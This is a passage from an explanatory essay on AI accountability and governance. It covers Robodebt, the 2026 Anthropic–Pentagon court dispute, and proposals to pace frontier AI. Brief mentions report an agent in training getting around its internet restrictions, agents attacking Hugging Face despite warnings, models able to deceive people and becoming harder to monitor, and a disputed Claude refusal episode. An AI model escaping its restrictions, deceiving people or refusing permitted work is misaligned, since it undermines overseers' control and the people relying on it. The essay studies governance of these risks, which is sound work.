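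The death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car in 2018, shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. The operator had been looking at her phone, and she deserved some of the blame. But Uber, which ran the test, chose the conditions in which her attention drifted. Investigators found that the company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

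A fair inquiry would examine whether another competent person in the operator's position, with the same time and information, would probably have prevented the harm. If so, blaming the operator is reasonable. If most people would have failed too, the inquiry should turn to whoever designed the job. At the benefits office, investigators should ask who chose eight minutes per file before they ask why a clerk missed an outdated address.

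An organisation can unintentionally create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system's failures that she had little power to prevent. A vendor's lawyers add a clause requiring the customer to verify all outputs, the customer adds this duty to its clerks' job description, and nobody works out whether the clerks can do it. Each step looks like ordinary caution, but the clerk ends up responsible for checks that neither organisation has given her time to do.

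### What Robodebt shows about those affected

Someone harmed by an automated decision usually cares more about getting it corrected than about who is to blame. Getting decisions corrected was very difficult under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and used a data match and some arithmetic rather than AI.

The government wanted to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures mostly covered longer periods, often a whole year, so the software spread the income evenly across the fortnights. For example, a woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The software would divide her annual income of A$26,000 by 26, and she would appear to have hidden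 A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

Under the scheme, she then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips that were several years old. If she couldn't, or didn't answer, the government raised a debt against her. It raised more than A$1.7 billion in such debts against more than 430,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The mothers of two young men told the commission that their sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

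The people affected weren't given proper reasons for their debts. The early letters were unclear, and many people didn't realise that the department would average their income if they didn't reply. A woman who doesn't know about the averaging wouldn't know to mention that she was unemployed from July. She can only say that the debt looks wrong, while the official on the phone sees a figure from the tax office.

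People could appeal their debts, but successful appeals didn't change the scheme. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals ruled several times that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. Those rulings were private and weren't binding in other cases. The government didn't challenge them and kept sending letters. When one woman took the government to the Federal Court, officials recalculated her debt as zero. The government didn't concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a second woman's case.

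The government repaid the money and later agreed to compensation, but by then many people had spent years paying off debts they had never owed. In 2024 an inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. The inquiry was at least right to look at officials rather than the staff who answered the phones, who hadn't designed the scheme.

Elected ministers approved Robodebt rather than passively accepting it, although officials had received legal advice in 2014 that it would probably need a change in the law. People with a mandate to decide can therefore still do great harm if those affected can't hold them to account. Lawyers call a decision contestable if people can effectively challenge it, and European law goes some way towards requiring this. Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person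 affected can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that they are also entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that giving them a formula isn't enough.

For the benefits office, contestability would mean a refusal letter that lists the facts behind the decision and where each came from, so that a claimant can spot any that are wrong. It would also mean continuing an existing payment until someone has heard the appeal. Most people never appeal, so when an appeal succeeds, the office should search its records for everyone else it refused for the same reason.

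### Who has a claim to decide

Appeals deal with decisions already made. Several groups also have some claim to decide in advance which AI systems get built and on what terms people use them.

**Developers** know their systems best, and a company can normally decide what it sells. Their main instrument is the safety policy, which commits a company to certain precautions as its models become more capable. But the company can rewrite the policy when keeping to it becomes expensive, so outsiders have little reason to rely on it. Anthropic had once promised not to train new models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a looser and vaguer version of its policy on 24 February, during a dispute with the Pentagon. The timing doesn't prove that the dispute caused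 the change.

**Deployers** know the setting, and the public holds them to account for the service. They can set limits through contracts. The benefits office could insist on notice of every model change, access to the logs and an affordable way to end the contract. This works if the office has other vendors to choose from and its lawyers know what to ask for. An article in Lawfare describes a broader trend in the United States towards "regulation by contract", in which individual procurement deals set the rules for military AI. It calls the approach flexible but profoundly inadequate, because procurement was never designed to settle such questions.

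**Workers** see errors that managers don't, and they suffer much of the harm when a system goes badly. Hollywood's screenwriters won rules on AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. Under their agreement, studios can't require a writer to use AI, must tell her if material they give her came from it, and can't reduce her credit or pay by treating AI output as the original work. She may use AI herself if the studio agrees. This is close to ideal worker participation, but it depended on a union strong enough to stop production. The agreement also left open whether studios may train AI on the writers' scripts, and unions have to renegotiate such agreements every few years.

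Most workers have far less bargaining power and depend on legislation. California's 2026 ban on dismissal by AI alone also protects people without a union. Its weak point is probably the word "alone". If a manager can satisfy the law by signing a list of names drawn up by software, employees will have the same problem as claimants under Article 22 of the GDPR. How well the law protects them will depend largely on whether courts ask what the manager looked at.

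**Affected people** have a claim to a say because the consequences fall on them, whether or not they chose the system. They can mainly appeal decisions, but appeals have the weaknesses that Robodebt revealed. They could have more say if the office consulted claimants before it bought a system. Ten recently unemployed people would probably have told the director that people in trouble often move house.

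**Governments** can bind everyone, including unwilling companies, and can be voted out. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are serious but centre on models that companies put on the market, and the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. The Commission also needs enough skilled staff to know what to ask for, and the companies can pay such people far more.

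Some governments rely on outside auditors instead. In 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, an audit law for frontier developers. An audit can establish whether a company did what it said it would do, which a safety policy alone cannot. It helps much less if the company's plan was weak. An auditor that the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, as Enron's accountants were.

Embedded evaluators would see more than an auditor who visits once a year. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent experts work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that these experts would have access like an employee's. Amodei's model is banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff. Banking is a good precedent, but it also shows the risk that supervisors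 will grow too close to the staff. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked a finance professor, David Beim, what had gone wrong with its supervision, and he reported in 2009 that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. People find it hard to stay suspicious of those they work beside and whose cooperation they need every day. While the arrangement is voluntary, the company can also limit what the evaluators see, much as OpenAI set the scope of METR's six-day investigation.

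The US federal government has mostly asked companies for promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. Under it, the Associated Press reported, the companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It may still have some effect, because a company that breaks a public promise to the president takes a political risk, but that risk depends on what the president cares about.

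**The wider public** has a claim because AI will affect people who never use it, and because societies can't easily undo some choices about it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten American adults said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. This shows dissatisfaction with the present arrangement, but not what people would give up for more control, and many respondents will have thought about the question for less than a minute.

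A citizens' assembly is meant to fix that. Organisers choose people at random, much as courts choose jurors, and give them time to hear experts and argue. Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 ordinary members and recommended ending a constitutional ban. It mattered because parliament took up its recommendations and put the main one to a referendum in 2018, in which voters ended the ban. Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI over three weekends in 2024, but they could only advise. Whoever sets the question also has a lot of influence, since an assembly asked how to make the best use of AI will probably never discuss whether to build a particular kind.

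Each of these claims remains valid despite the others. A developer's knowledge is a good reason to ask the developer how a model fails, but that knowledge doesn't give it the right to decide who gets benefits. An elected council has that right, though it may know nothing about how the model fails. The hard cases arise when the party with the knowledge and the party with the mandate disagree.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

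Such a disagreement reached the American courts in 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

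On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use a wartime production law to compel it. The threats implied that the company was both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

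The government's main argument is about democracy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in remarks quoted by Lawfare that no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed." Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a department's budget, but neither soldiers nor voters chose Anthropic's executives. If each supplier added its own moral conditions, the military would have to follow different private rules for each one.

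The department also has an argument about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the conservative America First Policy Institute, complains of the uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic can't see how the department uses Claude or switch the model off, but it trains the model, and training shapes what a model will refuse to do. No contract can fully remove that influence, and an officer who discovers a refusal in the middle of an operation can't get a new version in time.

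Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was never written to address, so "lawful" was a poor limit. It accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier.

Anthropic has a stronger case for its restriction on autonomous weapons than for its restriction on surveillance. A crane manufacturer can refuse to certify its crane for loads above ten tonnes without usurping anyone's authority, because it knows the crane and the builder can buy a stronger one. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons is largely similar, though the company also has an interest in avoiding the scandal of a failure. Its position on surveillance is partly a judgment about what the law should forbid. Many people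 share that judgment, but a company has no special standing to make it for a country.

Anthropic has standing to decide what it will help with, as anyone who sells something normally does. A refusal can amount to setting policy, though, if nobody else can supply the product. Opinio Juris reported in February that Claude was then the only AI model on a number of the department's classified systems, which gave Anthropic leverage. But Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from, and OpenAI soon signed a deal with the department. Given those alternatives, the restrictions limited what Anthropic sold far more than what the military could do.

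The democratic argument also wrongly treats a cabinet secretary as the whole elected government. A department that promises to do only what is lawful is usually the first to interpret what that means, often in secret, and voters can't judge uses they never hear about. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects that such rules shouldn't be made by haggling between an official and a supplier. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but his objection applies to the company too. Legislation would bind the department whichever supplier it used, and would also bind the suppliers' competitors. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that members of Congress have made proposals. But Congress may not act for years, and somebody has to set limits in the meantime.

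The courts had to decide something narrower, namely whether the government could lawfully respond to Anthropic's refusal as it did. Hegseth had used two different laws, so two courts ruled, and they disagreed:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent required? | Yes | No |
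| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, two to one |

Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's model, and she thought this left only a complaint that the department couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. The department had also kept negotiating after the designation, and Michael wrote to Amodei the next day that "we are very close here." Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

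The appeals court's majority thought the risk was real whatever Anthropic's motives. It worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Its evidence included an episode at a government agency where Claude had refused researchers' questions. The California ruling describes that episode as a mix-up that Anthropic helped to fix, in which the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under the second law as well, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

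The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. If it would, companies that want government business will be slow to warn about the limits of their products, and the public will lose some of the knowledge that makes developers' advice valuable.

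As of late November 2026, the designation that the appeals court upheld is in force, and the one that the California court struck down remains blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged it not to, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

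### Whether companies write the rules for themselves

Anthropic resisted the government's terms in this dispute, but it has also asked the government for more regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of computing power, and that the government be able to block any model that poses unacceptable risks. He also says Anthropic helped pass the Illinois law and others.

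Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms get regulation to serve their own interests. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of it in 2025, saying the company was using fear to get its way. In a hypothetical example, mandatory testing that cost $10 million per model would add 1 percent to the budget of a company spending $1 billion on training, but 20 percent to that of a company spending $50 million. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, so it could afford such tests.

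A threshold based on computing power would solve part of this problem, because small developers would fall below it. But somebody has to set and update the threshold, and the large companies will have the best data and the most lobbyists when that happens. A growing company would also face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that capture is happening. According to UA.News, he argues that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, while the debate on AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. That is a fair reason to doubt that capture has already succeeded, but it is less reassuring about the future, since technical committees keep meeting after public attention moves on. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and UA.News reports that one of the company's top lobbyists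 then promised to revise it. One point at issue was whether federal rules would override state laws, which would let every large developer escape stricter state rules. Amodei has since said that states should be free to go further, but people outside the company learned what was in the draft only because it leaked.

A rule can be good even if the company proposing it benefits. Airlines benefit from strict safety regulation because frightened people don't fly, and passengers benefit too. Companies that oppose regulation also have something to gain, so judging proposals by their sponsors' motives would rule out all of them. Looking at what a proposal would do is more useful. A rule is hard to explain as self-dealing if it could delay its sponsor's next model, leaves the company liable for damage, and lets an independent body choose the auditors. A rule that exempts the sponsor's existing products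 or shields it from lawsuits deserves much more suspicion.

Governments can also misuse such rules. An official with the power to block a model could approve a friendly company's product and keep finding faults in a critic's. Amodei wants to limit the power to four risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to protect it against political favouritism. His company has an obvious reason to want that after its year in court, but its competitors would need the same protection under a government that disliked them.

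## Setting the pace of development and deployment

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Both companies say they favour pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without halting them, so that safeguards and institutions can keep up. Sam Altman wrote in September, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. But people also use "slowing down" for some measures that don't slow the growth of capabilities at all.

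### What each measure slows

Companies train a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the company rewards good results. The company's own staff then use the model, often for months before the public gets it. A brake can apply at any of these points, or to the chips and customers on either side:

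| Measure | What it slows | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | The models it covers, while it lasts | Existing products, other research, rivals |
| Delayed release | Public use and misuse | Training, and the company's own use of the model |
| Limit on inputs such as computing power | The size and number of training runs and experiments | The search for methods that need less computing power |
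| Waiting period | Use of a new model to build the next one | Research by people and older models |
| Capability threshold | Work beyond the threshold, until safeguards are in place | Everything below the threshold |
| Slower adoption | Effects on workplaces and services | Nearly all development |

Delaying a model's release protects people from misuse of that model, but not from an accident during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Its developer can also use the unreleased model to build the next one, so capabilities may grow as fast as before.

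Computing power is attractive to limit because it is fairly easy to measure. However, a company that finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power can get around a cap without breaking it. A capability threshold avoids this problem because it applies to what the model can do. It doesn't slow a company down while its safeguards keep up with its models' capabilities, but it could hold the company back for years if they don't. It also requires somebody to judge when the safeguards are good enough.

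The benefits office can slow only its own adoption of AI. Its director might wait a year before renting the flagging system, which would protect her claimants from the system's early mistakes. Her delay wouldn't slow the development of frontier models unless so many customers waited that developers had less money for training.

### What has slowed so far

A company can easily change its mind about pausing AI development, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is understandable for a company that fears its rivals are less careful, but it removes the promise when competition makes carelessness most likely.

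In November, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), small-scale research continues in the meantime. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and is moving more than 100 others.

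OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused deployment-oriented reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, after an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost" and complains that it didn't know whether other companies were applying comparable standards.

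All of these pauses were voluntary, and the companies decided when each would end. Governments can impose firmer limits, though more slowly. Texas, for example, has put a hold on connecting data centres to its electricity grid. A 2025 state law had already required new customers that use 75 megawatts or more to accept being cut off in a grid emergency. Such measures usually have more to do with electricity supply than with the risks of AI.

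A hold on grid connections for new data centres slows the growth of computing power, but not immediately, because existing data centres keep running and new ones take a long time to build. Companies can also avoid the hold by building in another state or generating their own power. It is a crude way to pace AI, since it may delay data centres that store family photos as well as those that train frontier models, but a company can't end it by changing its own policy.

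### What Amodei proposes

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI (recursive self-improvement), and the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. This was a guess about models that didn't exist yet, but he runs a company that builds such models.

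The essay links to a public letter also named "Pacing the Frontier." Amodei's own plan has three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states, including China. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* reports that he described several levels of international agreement, under which countries could ban plainly dangerous uses, test models jointly before release, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement or, hardest of all, slow or pause development generally.

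The November essay turns the plan into an outline for American law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
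3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to do.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing by capability.** Once models reached certain capabilities, the government could block their training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

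The law would cover internal use because a model can do damage, and help build its successor, before any customer sees it. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

The waiting period is the most unusual of these ideas. Amodei wants people to have time to study each new model before it helps build the next. He doesn't object to all use of AI in AI research, which ranges from filtering data to a model building its successor without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which the new model can still do safety and security work.

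A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because research continues without the new model. Suppose a successor would take six months to build without the new model's help, and three months with it. If the company has to wait three months, it does half of the work in that time. The new model then helps it finish the other half in a month and a half. The successor takes four and a half months instead of three, so a wait of three months has delayed it by only a month and a half. In general, if a new model multiplies the speed of research by *s*, a waiting period of length *d* delays the next model by

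*d* × (1 − 1/*s*),

provided that the wait ends before the next model is finished. The delay is therefore longer for models that speed up research more, and a new one occurs with each generation.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and advocates a pause, has modelled the effect in more detail. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates:

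| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These forecasts are very uncertain. They also assume that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which is stricter than what Amodei proposed.

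In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Pausing one activity for six weeks loses little time if researchers keep improving their methods and can use the improvements when pretraining starts. The estimate doesn't include security improvements, and Anthropic may have made substantial ones in those weeks.

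### OpenAI's limits and its yardstick

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how much more intelligent than people superintelligence becomes, and that these limits can rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. OpenAI argues that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is vastly beyond their understanding. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, which limits the speed of progress, this principle limits how far progress may go. The second principle is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

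The second principle requires some way to measure capability, and OpenAI thinks the most promising is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

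log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 90, 50 and 20 percent would score about 0.80. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and right would score zero.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, presents the case for using it. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from the prediction it learns in pretraining, while other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's scores. The last column assumes natural logarithms and is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that such a model gives to the correct token:

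| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until people can better understand and monitor AI. For example, they might first have to find a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he thinks a surge of advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027". He doubts work on alignment and monitoring will keep up, even with AI's help.

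Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure for pacing AI development, because it also falls when a company finds a more efficient way to train. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who for this reason calls it a better basis for pacing than computing power alone. Mowshowitz agrees that it is a good candidate for one of several measures.

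A limit based on perplexity scores would be much harder to use across companies. OpenAI measured these scores on its own internal code, which its competitors don't have. If it published the code as a common test, the code could end up in other models' training data, and those models would score too well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. Small differences in score also matter. GPT-3.5 is only about 0.3 away from the range where OpenAI expects new transformative abilities, so a slightly easier test text could put a model on the wrong side of a limit.

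A company could also stay within the limit while making its model more capable. Pachocki admits in his post that a model can do more by reasoning step by step, though this doesn't lower its perplexity. A developer near the limit would then have a reason to spend more on reinforcement learning, because perplexity reflects little of the improvement it brings. Models have gained abilities as perplexity fell, but nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Regulators might be able to infer from a lower score that a model is probably more capable than its predecessor, but they would still have to test whether it can break into a hospital's computers.

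Pachocki proposed no first limit and no date. Until developers agree on both, the yardstick doesn't slow anyone down.

### Whether pacing would make AI safer

The case for pacing depends on four claims:

1. Safeguards are falling behind capabilities.
2. Companies would use extra time to close the gap.
3. Others can verify that companies keep to the limits.
4. Rivals won't cancel the gain by pressing ahead.

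There is fairly good evidence that safeguards are falling behind. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and it failed to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face despite several warnings. Capabilities also seem to be growing faster. In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Kahn (2026) describes METR's estimate that, by October, AI research at Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, probably mostly because of automation. METR wasn't very confident in the figure, and the true speed-up could be anywhere from 30 percent to a tripling.

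AI may speed up safety research as well. But if safety and capabilities research both went twice as fast, people would have only half as long to notice that something had gone wrong, even if safeguards stayed the same number of months behind. Courts and parliaments also wouldn't work twice as fast.

It is less certain that companies would spend extra time on safety. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI from models too weak to be dangerous. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study dangerous behavior directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

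Anthropic did use part of its six weeks this way. It says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That is a lot of work, though the number is weak evidence of how serious the problems were. The company didn't let METR assess how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which is what an outsider would most want to know. A rule that gives companies more time could therefore also require them to report how they use it.

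Lifland doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, a slowdown of a few months would help mainly by giving people practice at slowing down.

Outsiders could verify some limits more easily than others. An inspector can confirm that a large training run hasn't started, because such a run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. A waiting period is harder to check, because a researcher can break it by asking the new model a single question about training, which leaves only a line in a log. Anthropic's exemption for safety work also makes it harder to tell which work is allowed, since a tool that finds mistakes in code helps the team training the next model as much as it helps the security team.

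Embedded evaluators could look at the logs and talk to the researchers. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports will restrain a company that wants to game them. Anthropic has one framework written to comply with a California law and another it wrote for itself. So the limits can probably be verified inside a cooperative company, but nobody has tested this on an uncooperative one.

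Doubts about rivals apply first to other American companies. While Anthropic was delaying pretraining, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Google is as careful as Anthropic, the delay may have given it customers without making anyone less safe. If Google is less careful, the delay may have done some harm. A law would solve this problem among American companies. It would also help with competition law, which makes companies wary of agreeing among themselves to produce less. Altman thinks companies can start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, but OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know its rivals' standards suggests that this approach has limits.

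### Objections at home

Pacing delays the benefits of AI along with its dangers. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would eventually save a million lives a year, a rule that postponed this by four months would result in about 333,000 preventable deaths. If the rule also lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing all eight billion people by 0.005 percentage points, it would save 400,000 lives on average, more than the delay would lose. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, and assuming a smaller one can reverse the conclusion. The harm from a delay still grows with its length, which favours rules that end when the safeguards are ready over rules that last a fixed number of years.

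The drawbacks also depend on the type of pacing. A waiting period before a new model can be used for AI research still lets hospitals use it immediately. Holding back the release keeps the model from hospitals but can still let its developer use it for AI research.

Another objection is that pacing protects the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes nothing about aligning the officials who could block a model, and repeats the charge of regulatory capture. Audits and paperwork do favour large companies, but a ceiling on capability works against the leader, which has to stop there while others catch up. A cap on computing power would also restrict the biggest companies first.

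Some people doubt that the companies mean it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American earlier in 2026 that an Anthropic proposal to slow down wasn't genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for restraint. Anthropic's delay and its pause in releases have since provided evidence against the simplest version of this charge. But they are still much smaller than what Amodei wants the law to require, since his 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends.

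Others think the proposals are sincere but far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Casar said that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. Amodei replies to such demands that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he'd want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. That is a good question because only the first of Amodei's reasons depends on other countries.

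The American government is the most immediate obstacle to a slowdown. President Trump rejected one in September because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's speed limit needs an act of Congress and an agency willing to enforce it. Companies can do some pacing without either, but they can't compel a competitor to join. China's government was also unenthusiastic. Its state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The plan gives some grounds for this charge, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China.

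### Whether China would overtake

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that much of China's speed comes from following the United States. It said that many people are therefore mostly wrong to assume that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed and take the lead if American companies slowed down.

Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation). They can also adopt methods that Americans have shown to work, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist saving energy by riding close behind the leader.

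Its estimate combines work by two organisations. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates how large the gap would be without distillation:

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad.
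2. Going by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
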